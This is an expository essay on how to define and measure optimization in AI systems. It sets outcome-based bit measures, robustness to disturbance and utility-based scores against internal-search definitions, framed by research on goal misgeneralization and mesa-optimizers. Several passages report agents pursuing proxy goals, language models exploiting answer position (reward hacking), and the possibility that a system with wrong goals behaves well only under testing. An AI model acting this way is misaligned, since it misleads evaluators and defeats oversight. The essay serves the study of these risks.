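# Measuring optimization by outcomes or by internal search

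## The question and the ideas it rests on

In artificial intelligence, to optimize is to push the state of things towards the better end of some scale, and an optimizer is whatever does the pushing. Researchers disagree about which systems count as optimizers. Some use outcome measures, which judge a system by what it brings about and how unlikely or dependable that result is, without examining the system's internals. Others reserve the word for systems that perform internal search, meaning that they evaluate options and select those that score high on an objective they represent. The disagreement matters in practice because trained neural networks sometimes stay skilful in new conditions while working towards an end nobody intended, and it would help to know in advance which networks are prone to this.

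In one maze game, an agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by walking onto it with a key, which uses up the key. The designers reward only the opening of chests. Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, imagined a small network trained on this game that has learned to head for the nearest key. It follows the wall until a key comes into view, then steps towards it. This is a reflex policy, a mapping from observations to actions that compares no options when it runs. It can be compared with a second agent that uses a map to lay out possible routes, counts the keys along each and takes the route with the most. Suppose the training mazes are simple enough that both agents walk over the same squares and pick up the same keys.

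The keys don't distinguish the planner from the network, so by that measure either both are optimizing or neither is. If we judge by the computation instead, only the planner is optimizing. Barnett's answer to whether the network is optimizing was "Hardly, it's just applying a heuristic."

Either answer has a drawback for a safety researcher. If the reflex agent is not an optimizer, it is left out of any inquiry confined to optimizers, even though it will keep chasing keys once they stop being useful, just as the planner will. Barnett made this objection to the term in his title, "mesa-optimizer" (a trained model that itself performs internal search), because it excludes good examples of the failure it was introduced to discuss. If the reflex agent is an optimizer, a researcher can no longer infer from the word how an agent works internally. Someone who looks in the reflex agent's network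 for a stored objective to read and correct will find only a wall-following habit and a pull towards keys. Nor can the researcher infer from the word that the planner could probably cope with a maze where wall-following fails.

### Ranking outcomes

An outcome is how things stand when the game ends, here the number of chests open and keys in hand. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best but does not measure how much better one is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) requires such a ranking to be complete, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If a ranking meets these conditions and the set of outcomes is finite, each outcome can be given a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. This numbering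 is called an ordinal utility function, and any other numbering that keeps the same order works equally well.

That freedom causes a problem when outcomes depend on chance, because renumbering them can change which gamble has the higher average. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. If the top outcome is renumbered 10, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better. Choosing between gambles therefore requires a cardinal utility function, one in which the gaps between the numbers mean something. The usual way to set those gaps is to use the agent's preferences between gambles. If an agent is indifferent between opening two chests for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of opening three and a 1/4 chance of opening none, then the utility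 of two chests is three quarters of the way from the utility of none to the utility of three.

The planner in the maze needs only a ranking of outcomes if it knows where every route leads. If a trapdoor opens half the time, the planner needs utilities, which represent how much better one outcome is than another. The same distinction matters when measuring a system from outside, because a measure based only on a ranking gives a near miss and a catastrophe the same score if each ranks one place below the intended result.

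### Probability, bits and entropy

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Each side of a fair coin has probability 1/2, and each face of a fair eight-sided die has probability 1/8. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) counted possibilities on a logarithmic scale whose unit is the bit. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits because together they have 2^N possible states. So a coin toss carries 1 bit, and a roll of the eight-sided die carries 3 bits because 8 = 2^3.

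The same scale works for single events. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rolling an 8 carries 3 bits and rolling a 7 or an 8 (probability 1/4) carries 2 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, so a 20-bit event has about one chance in a million of happening.

Entropy is the average of this figure over a whole distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair eight-sided die has an entropy of 3 bits because every face is equally likely. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since the common result carries little information and the surprising one is rare. A die loaded to land on 8 every time has an entropy of zero, and so does a die loaded to land on 1 every time. A drop in entropy shows that something has narrowed the outcomes, but we need a preference ordering to tell whether they narrowed in a good direction. Outcome measures that count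 in bits therefore need both a measure of narrowing and a preference ordering.

### What goes wrong after training

During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's numerical parameters until it scores well on the training examples. In use, the network receives whatever inputs its users give it. Any difference between the conditions in training and in use is a distribution shift. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that such a shift can cause trouble because two settings of the parameters can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which setting training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (roughly, the sorts of solution it finds easily) and on chance factors such as the random numbers training started from.

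*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers mazes where keys open chests, and compares the true goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour because keys are scarce and chests are plentiful. With 10 keys and 3 chests, pursuing the proxy goal means making long detours for keys that will never open anything. An agent that trains only where keys are scarce gets almost no feedback about which goal to follow. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran such an experiment, training an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and testing it on mazes with the proportions reversed. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use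 only half of them.

In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent after a distribution shift but works towards an unintended end. Its competence distinguishes this from ordinary breakage, and Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot, avoiding obstacles as well as before, and incurred penalties that it could observe. This was a much worse failure than getting stuck, and an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

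Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would produce good performance faster than learning from scratch. Without tuning, its behaviour must fit some other task and not the intended one. They point out that this doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues instead require that the model get low reward and that its behaviour be better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by an unoptimized policy. Both definitions rely on behaviour, so an account of optimization based on internal search has to predict something observable in behaviour to justify its use here.

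Other definitions are looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, which, taken literally, would also cover plain mistakes. Barnett used an earlier term, malign generalization, for a system whose behaviour in use is so bad that its designers would have preferred it to fail completely. That definition is based on harm and doesn't mention goals. Goal misgeneralization can also occur outside mazes. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the training questions all had their correct answer in position A, and the language models learned to pursue that position.

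### Three definitions in twelve years

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) scored an outcome by how improbable it would be to do at least as well under a baseline distribution, meaning the probabilities of outcomes without optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined training processes that produce mesa-optimizers, and defined an optimizer by its internal search. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) returned to what an observer can see, but used robustness instead of improbability. It defined an optimizing system as one that moves to a small set of target configurations from many starting points, despite disturbance. Experiments by Langosco and colleagues, and then by Shah and colleagues, provided trained agents for testing these ideas.

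### Watching and inspecting

The choice of definition affects how an evaluator tests a system. An evaluator using an outcome measure would naturally vary the system's surroundings and observe what happens. The search definition requires inspecting the network, because behavior alone cannot show whether the system is searching internally.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated grids written out as text. The researchers reflected and rotated the grids and swapped start with goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. They then added a key to grids that had no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it. As with the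 two agents in the maze, we can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the model was planning. A habit of stepping towards keys could produce those figures, and so could a planner that places a small value on having one. To investigate further, the researchers trained probes, small models that extract information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves.

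They give two reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. A system may fail consistently because it lacks skill, so its failures may reveal little about its goals. A system with the wrong goals might also behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals. Inspection has a weakness too. In the discussion under his essay, Barnett pointed out that a technique for extracting a network's objective presupposes a clean, explicit objective. Used on the reflex agent, the technique might find nothing, and an evaluator could mistake that for a good sign.

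### What counts as a prediction

To test whether a definition of optimization predicts goal misgeneralization, someone has to apply it before the distribution shift, record the result, and check it against what happens afterward. The order matters because once an agent has collected every key in a maze, anyone can say that its goal was to collect keys. Even then, more than one goal may fit the behavior. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that ran to the right-hand end of every level, and they needed further experiments to tell whether it was trying to move right or trying to reach the wall.

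Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of forecast. They trained agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, with either one target or two in succession, then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes containing a pair of objects. Some of the 276 pairs included shapes that no agent had seen in training. Brown and Young tried to predict these choices from the training history and measured the distance between the predicted and observed choice frequencies. The choices were orderly enough to be worth predicting. When they gave each object a single score, fitted to some of an agent's choices, the scores picked the favoured object in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Their forecasting method does not require deciding whether an agent is an optimizer under either definition, so a definition of optimization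 ought to add something to what we can already learn from the training record.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. A measure computed from training behaviour alone then cannot show which goal the system will follow. It may still show whether the system will stay competent, which is half of the prediction. For the other half, evaluators can build mazes before release in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, but only for the shifts that somebody has thought of.

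While the two key collectors are still in the training mazes, any measure computed from their results gives them equal scores, but only the planner counts as an optimizer under the search definition. In mazes crowded with keys, both neglect the chests, so the equal scores were right, and anyone who worried only about the planner would have missed the same failure in the reflex agent. The equal scores were wrong for mazes where the keys lie among detached walls in the middle, out of sight of the outer wall, because there the reflex agent circles the edge and collects nothing while the planner keeps gathering keys.

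## Scoring an outcome by how improbable it was

A count in bits and a preference ordering fit together if we ask how likely things were to turn out at least this well with no optimization going on. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky takes the outcome that a process produced, adds up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks as high or higher, and converts the total into bits:

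optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of a process that can end in any of eight ways, all equally likely in the baseline distribution, and ends in the second best. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, and the worst scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good.

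If a process gives different results on different runs, its score is the average of the bits for each outcome, weighted by how often that outcome occurs. A process that draws at random from the eight outcomes therefore scores 1.09 bits on average. So a positive score by itself isn't evidence of optimization, and an evaluator should compare it with the baseline's score.

As with the loaded dice, a process that always produces the worst of the eight outcomes lowers entropy by 3 bits, the same as one that always produces the best. But the process that produces the worst outcome has an optimization power of 0 bits, compared with 3 bits for the other. A process that produces the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time lowers entropy by 2 bits and averages 1.5 bits of optimization power.

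Yudkowsky connects this to physics with the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. You don't know how the switch is set, and you force it to the safe setting. That removes one bit of entropy from the switch, so the second law of thermodynamics requires you to add at least one bit somewhere else, perhaps by radiating a photon of waste heat. Total entropy has not gone down, but things have become more ordered relative to your preferences, because you care about the switch and not the photon. If people cared equally about every physical detail, the second law would prevent them from optimizing anything.

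### When assuming a goal is justified

Anyone can make a result score highly by choosing the preference ordering afterwards. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares the resulting string the most desirable one, the outcome scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky rules this out with a condition that resembles the minimum message length principle, which favours a hypothesis if stating it and then the data takes fewer bits than stating the data alone. Reporting 30 tosses takes 30 bits. Naming the exact string as somebody's goal also takes 30 bits, plus more for the claim that somebody wanted it, so including the goal doesn't shorten the message.

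A second condition is that no simpler account would serve equally well. If a coin comes up heads every time, "it wants to land heads" shortens the report of the tosses, but so does "it always lands heads", which mentions no wanting. According to Yudkowsky, describing a system by its goal works better when we can disturb the system and can't predict its steps in detail, but can still predict where it will end up. Flint's definition uses this resistance to disturbance as its only criterion, and other researchers have developed formal measures of goal-directedness based on how much assuming a goal simplifies prediction.

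The observer usually has to infer the goal too. They then use some of the evidence to support the claim that an optimizer exists, some to work out its preferences, and some to estimate its power. Only the remaining evidence can test the hypothesis.

Suppose an agent moving at random would pick up every key in a maze once in 1,000 runs. An agent that has learned to collect keys, and gets them all, scores about 10 bits when the evaluator ranks outcomes by keys collected. If the evaluator instead uses the intended ordering, which ranks outcomes by chests opened in the time allowed, the same run might score almost nothing, and so would a run by an agent that had broken down. An evaluator who uses only the intended ordering will therefore see optimization power drop after a distribution shift, but won't know whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has stopped working.

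Even with the right ordering, the number of bits doesn't measure how strongly an outcome supports the presence of an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a setting where any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome there has a probability of at most 1/1024 without optimization, but an optimizer would never produce it, so it is evidence against one. The commenter compared the measure to p-values, which also give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To weigh the evidence, we need the probability of the particular outcome both with and without an optimizer.

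### Leaving the agent out of the baseline

The score depends on the baseline distribution, and it isn't obvious where that distribution comes from. Yudkowsky's stock example is a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict the turns. Suppose there are ten junctions with three ways out of each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport. If the baseline is a driver who turns at random, arriving has a probability of 1 in 59,049 and scores nearly 16 bits.

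But you don't believe that your friend turns at random. Your actual beliefs already include the friend's competence, as Demski (2023) pointed out in *Meaning and Agency*. If you are 99% sure of arriving and use that as the baseline, arrival scores about 0.01 bits. To get a sensible score, you have to forget your friend's skill while keeping everything else you know about cars and roads. Demski suspected that any written procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, the measure could only check agents that we had already located.

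Alex Altair, who has been building a theory of optimization on Yudkowsky's measure, replied in the comments that people do this all the time with meaningful results. For example, someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses can use the beliefs they held a moment earlier. Someone wondering how competent a friend is can imagine a typical person in the friend's position. Demski agreed that people can do it but still doubted that any satisfying mathematical version could work without some other way of detecting agents.

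I think the difficulty is less serious for a trained agent in a simulator, but only if we can swap the agent out.

A simulator already separates the agent from its surroundings, because the agent affects the maze only through the actions it sends. The evaluator can replace those actions with a reference agent's and record what happens. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes such a reference agent, which might take no action. Demski's objection still applies to a company, or to a part of a network that might be pursuing its own goals, because nobody has defined in advance where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

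The choice of reference agent still changes the score. If the reference agent stands still, it never picks up a key, so picking up even one has a baseline probability of zero and scores infinitely many bits. An agent that moves at random gives a finite score. For continuous outcomes, the score also depends on which quantity the baseline treats as uniformly distributed. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to one metre, where smaller is better, and it cuts one with half-metre sides. If every side length is equally likely in the baseline, the tile scores 1 bit. If every area is equally likely, it scores 2 bits, because a half-metre tile has a quarter of the largest area. In the discussion of *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), by Demski and three co-authors, one of them noted that switching to entropy doesn't help, since its usual extension to continuous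 quantities also depends on the choice of coordinates.

Demski's own proposal lets observers keep their honest beliefs and doesn't require them to imagine a world without the optimizer. Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if she would make the same choice as Bob were she pursuing that goal herself and knew what he had chosen. Suppose a coin has landed and only Bob has seen it. If Alice wanted to guess the coin correctly, she would copy Bob's guess, so she regards him as optimizing for a correct guess.

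The drawback is that endorsement is a yes-or-no matter. Demski hoped to get a ranking by asking whether Alice would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but a commenter showed that this ranking can fail to be transitive. Suppose Zoe reads the coin wrongly once in 100 times, Yan reads it wrongly once in four, and Xi announces only whether Zoe has made a mistake. Alice follows Zoe over Yan, and Yan over Xi. But when she hears from both Zoe and Xi, she goes against Zoe if Xi reports a mistake. Another commenter asked whether a strong chess player could ever recognize a weaker one as an agent, since the strong player wouldn't copy the weaker one's moves. Demski proposed judging the weaker player from the standpoint of someone with less knowledge or computing power, which again requires choosing a baseline.

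### Whether knowing the mechanism abolishes the optimizer

If optimization power measures surprise, an engineer who understands a system completely should seemingly find no optimization in it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that an optimization algorithm you wrote yourself would then not count as one, because you would know where it would end up.

Altair replied that the measure is how surprised you would be by the result if you believed no optimizer was present, so learning how the optimizer works doesn't change it. The commenter objected that this was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair then separated the measure from the definition. Optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how much of it happened, much as length measures an object's size without defining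 what an object is.

That reply works for the score, because the engineer and a baffled onlooker will compute the same number of bits once an evaluator has fixed the baseline and the ordering. It doesn't work for Yudkowsky's second condition, which depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts this, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human from the workings of the brain without needing to mention goals. *Vingean Agency* (2022), also by Demski, describes a kind of agency that disappears in this way. Bob can at first predict Alice only by working out what would serve her ends, but once he understands the world better than she does, he can predict her moves directly. A commenter thought this was no special problem, because density is still a good concept even though anyone who could track every molecule could predict a helium balloon's rise without it.

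An evaluator who reads the reflex agent's network and finds a wall-following habit might no longer need to describe the agent as wanting keys. But that finding wouldn't lower the number of bits the agent achieves or the number of keys it takes.

### Easy outcomes and hard ones

Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that the measure leaves out difficulty. In the commenter's example, one button brings about the best possible world and another gives you a taco. Pressing either button takes the same effort, but if the baseline spreads probability evenly over all possible states of the world, pressing the first scores vastly more.

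As a partial fix, the commenter considered using a more realistic baseline, with probabilities that reflect how easy it is to get a taco in Berkeley and how hard it is in a desert. For the buttons, the baseline might be someone who presses one at random. The best world then has a probability of 1/2 and scores 1 bit, while the taco, as the worse of the two results, scores 0. That seems about right for a single choice between two options, and it credits the rest of the achievement to whoever built the buttons. But the commenter worried that finding the correct baseline amounts to working out which tasks are hard, which is what the measure was supposed to determine.

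Effort can also differ when the outcome and the baseline are the same. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the formula ignores the number of trials. One compared a program that climbs a single smooth hill with a program that finds the highest of many peaks. If points that high are equally rare in both landscapes, the two programs get the same score, though the second task looks harder. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which depends on who is searching, since a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. The essay makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine has to search afresh in every game.

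In the discussion of Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the commenter localdeity gave sharper examples where the number of bits doesn't match the difficulty. Typing 100 chosen digits picks out one possibility in 10^100, or about 332 bits. Raising your net worth to a trillion dollars, out of all the whole-dollar amounts up to that figure, is only about 40 bits but much harder. Another example is placing ten heavy rocks in a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row each pick out one arrangement in about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but the top row takes more lifting.

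Wentworth answered that the examples look at only part of the world. Energy matters because it is limited and could have been used for something else, so a full account would include what the lifting prevented. Localdeity pointed out that thermodynamics doesn't support this. A charged battery has few possible states and the waste heat from using it has many, so leaving the battery alone may narrow the world more than using its energy on a difficult task. Localdeity's argument seems stronger, because bits measure how selective the result is, and there is no general reason for selectivity to track the resources used.

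One way to account for the resources a system uses is to compare it with blind search. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) suggests building a universal measure of efficiency by comparing a solution with the brute-force approach. The comparison is simple for Yudkowsky's measure, because drawing repeatedly from the baseline takes 2^b tries on average to find an outcome that scores b bits. A 20-bit outcome takes about a million tries. A system that finds one after examining 1,000 options has cut the number of tries by a factor of about 1,000, or roughly 10 bits, and a system that examines a million options does no better than blind search.

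This separates clever search from brute force, but it requires counting the options the agent considered, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal, so the resulting figure is no longer an outcome measure. The reflex agent considers no options when it runs, and all its tries took place in training. It is unclear whether those tries should count as the agent's, and Yudkowsky raised the same problem about Deep Blue.

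### Counting how much better an outcome is

The bit measures so far use only a ranking of outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that also used utilities, since coming second out of three seems more of an achievement when second place is nearly as good as first. Altair disagreed, arguing that optimization only requires a system's state to move up an ordering, and that utilities become necessary for agents because they have to choose between gambles.

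*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* shows why it is hard to compare agents using only a ranking of outcomes. If two agents' results vary from run to run, comparing the agents means comparing gambles, and the ranking may not determine which gamble is better. Averaging the bits always gives an answer, but it treats them as a utility function, and the gaps between that function's values come from the baseline instead of from anyone's preferences.

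The first attempt in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces probability with a share of utility. It measures each utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect this fraction. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0 because it and the best outcome together account for the whole total. It would score 0 however close its utility was to the best, so the measure fails on the case that motivated it.

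MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure for another reason: adding an invented outcome with zero probability and terrible utility changes the scores. They wrote that this could make the score arbitrarily low. In the present example, adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million instead raises the scores of the middle and best outcomes to about 0.58 and 1.58, which are Yudkowsky's original figures. They were still right that the measure is unstable, since an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the scores.

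### Utility as the length of a description

Wentworth tried a different way to convert utility into bits. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, using −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P. Wentworth's approach uses a code that gives short descriptions to the things you want. For example, if the code is built for a world that probably contains a house, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

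To do this for any utility function u over finitely many outcomes, define an artificial probability for each outcome x:

M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of x then has length

−log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, each extra unit of utility takes exactly one bit off the description. Averaging over whatever outcomes a process produces gives

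expected description length = log₂ Z − expected utility

so making one as small as possible makes the other as large as possible. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. A process that always gives the middle outcome needs 1.64 bits. A coin flip between the worst and the best needs 2.64 on average. The difference is 1 bit, and the difference in expected utility is 1 as well.

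Because the match is exact, the difference in bits depends on the scale chosen for the utilities. Multiplying every utility by 2 represents the same preferences, but Z becomes 1 + 64 + 256 = 321, the two processes need 2.33 and 4.33 bits, and the difference between them is now 2. Multiplying by 10 instead makes the difference 10. Wentworth noted that each utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for every positive scale factor. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that the equivalence is sound but doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization, because its bits only restate utility.

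The expected description length is the entropy of the actual outcomes plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and M, which is the number of extra bits needed when using a code designed for M. For the sure middle outcome, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 1.64. The coin flip has the same divergence but an entropy of 1, so it does worse only because it is unpredictable. This gives a different picture of what an optimizer does, since maximizing expected utility when entropy can't change amounts to making the world resemble M as closely as possible. A commenter, mattmacdermott, showed that the same term appears in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose agents act to bring about the observations they prefer.

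Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this could work for someone who always wants more paperclips, since utility would have no upper limit but no description can be shorter than 0 bits. Wentworth answered that Z becomes infinite and every description becomes infinitely long. But the differences in length stay finite, and they are enough to guide a choice.

An older result avoids the problem of units. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) showed that the standard axioms for expected utility also imply choosing whatever is most likely to meet an uncertain target. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the utilities 0, 3 and 4 become 0, 0.75 and 1, which we can read as each outcome's chance of meeting the target. The sure middle outcome then succeeds with probability 0.75 and the coin flip with probability 0.5. Doubling the original utilities changes neither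 figure. But these success rates include no comparison with what would have happened without optimization.

### Six conditions and what they leave

After these attempts MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It should take a baseline distribution p, the distribution q that a process actually produces, and a utility function u, and it should satisfy six conditions:

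1. Small changes in p, q or u produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. If q has the same expected utility as p, the score is zero.
5. If one process has a higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
6. If a process behaves like A with probability λ and like B otherwise, its score is λ times A's score plus (1 − λ) times B's.

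The second and third conditions are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point. The sixth makes the score of a process the average of the scores of its outcomes, just as entropy is the average information of single events. Another hope was that the measure would provide information that expected utility doesn't.

It can't, and the proof is short. By condition 6, we can write the score of any process as an average of f(x), where f(x) is the score for producing outcome x every time. So f works like a utility function, and scoring a process means taking its expected value. By condition 5, f ranks processes in the same order as u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility tells us that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so f = a·u + b for some positive a. Condition 4 requires the baseline to score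 zero, which fixes b. What remains is

score = a × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

Conditions 2 and 3 mean that a must change when we rescale u. We could, for example, divide by the gap between the best and worst utilities. The value of a may depend on the baseline in more complicated ways, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left open the possibility that some clever choice of a would be interesting. For a given baseline and set of preferences, however, the score is always the gain in expected utility, measured in some unit.

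Yudkowsky's measure satisfies conditions 2, 3 and 6 and violates the others. For example, with the three outcomes that have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and equal baseline probabilities, a process that always gives the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but scores higher, with an average of 0 and 1.58 bits, or 0.79. The measure in effect assigns the outcomes utilities of 0, 0.58 and 1.58, which exaggerates the small gap between the top two. A measure that met all six conditions would give the coin flip a negative score, because its expected utility is below the baseline's 2.33.

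Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on what we want to measure. One reader objected to conditions 4 and 5 with the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a stranger and get away with it. The job pays more, but it isn't clear that the robbery takes less optimization. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found this view reasonable and said the opposing intuition was that only useful optimization deserves credit. The reader's view seems more relevant for predicting what a trained system can bring about, because a system can be very good at reaching improbable states that nobody values much.

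Yudkowsky's essay also contains a way to keep the coin flip from scoring higher. If we know a plan's likely consequences and have utilities, we can score the plan by how improbable it is that a randomly chosen plan would have at least as high an expected utility. A plan that guarantees the middle outcome then always scores at least as well as a plan to flip the coin. This method requires a baseline distribution over plans, which is harder to specify than one over outcomes.

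### Least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up condition 6. The idea is to measure how far a process has disturbed the baseline, but to give credit only for as much disturbance as its result required. Among all distributions whose expected utility is at least as high as the one achieved, find the distribution r closest to the baseline p, and take the divergence between them as the score:

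score = smallest D(p‖r), where D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/r(x))

In the three-outcome example, the process that always gives the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. The distribution closest to the baseline with the same expected utility moves a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best, giving probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence from the baseline is 0.14 bits. The process changed the baseline much more, by eliminating two of the three outcomes, but most of that change was unnecessary for an expected utility of 3.

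When a process does worse than the baseline, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would raise the process to the baseline's expected utility. The coin flip's expected utility is a third of a unit below the baseline's. Raising the probability of the best outcome from 1/2 to 7/12 makes up the difference, so the coin flip scores −0.02 bits. The two processes are now in the same order as their expected utilities.

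Garrabrant's measure meets the other five conditions. Because it fails the sixth, we can't score individual outcomes and average them, so it has an analogue of entropy but no analogue of the information in a single event. Suppose success and failure are equally likely in the baseline. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.03 bits, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.74. If we use each agent for half the runs, the success rate is 75%, which scores 0.21 bits, well below the average of the two scores.

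On the same task, Garrabrant's score depends heavily on reliability. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the score from 2.3 bits to 4.0, while Yudkowsky's average only moves from 0.99 to 0.999. At 100%, Garrabrant's score is infinite. An evaluator who has seen an agent succeed in 100 out of 100 trials can't tell which of these figures applies, because an agent with a 99% success rate would produce the same record more than a third of the time.

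## Reaching the same target despite disturbance

An agent that succeeds in 100 trials out of 100 might still fail if someone moved the keys halfway through a run. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint uses this kind of interference to test for optimization. A physical system's configuration space is the set of all possible arrangements of its parts. The target set is a small part of that space where the system tends to end up, and the basin of attraction is a larger part, containing the target set, from which the system gets there. A system is an optimizing system if it keeps moving toward the same target set after a disturbance.

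The system has to include whatever moves it toward the target. When people are building a house, the system includes the builders, their food and their blueprint as well as the timber. If someone knocked down a wall overnight, the builders would rebuild it the next day. An observer can see this recovery without first deciding which part of the system is the agent, whereas Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline that leaves the agent out.

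### Overwriting the answer

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with an estimate, x = 1, and tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

(x² − 2)²

The quantity is zero when x is √2. On each pass, the program works out the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is almost flat.

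Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the running program's estimate with 5. The slope there is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and later estimates continue down towards 1.414. Few programs can recover from a change like this. If you overwrote a variable that a web server was using to answer a request, the server would probably crash or send back the wrong page.

The basin of attraction for the program printed in the essay is much smaller than Flint claims, which is every number the computer can store as an estimate. Any estimate from just above 0 up to about 15.8 leads to √2. An estimate of −1 leads to −√2, whose square is also 2. At 0 the slope is exactly zero, so the program stops immediately with the wrong answer. From 100, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers are too large for the computer. Flint says that a system "dies" when a disturbance pushes it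 out of its basin, and typing in a single number can do that to this program.

### Balls, trees and satellites

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way down, but a fence across the slope stops it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the fence, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. Flint sees a continuous scale from the ball alone to the ball with the robot, with no point where optimization begins.

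The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping one bit in its memory could disable it, and reversing the sign of one calculation could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

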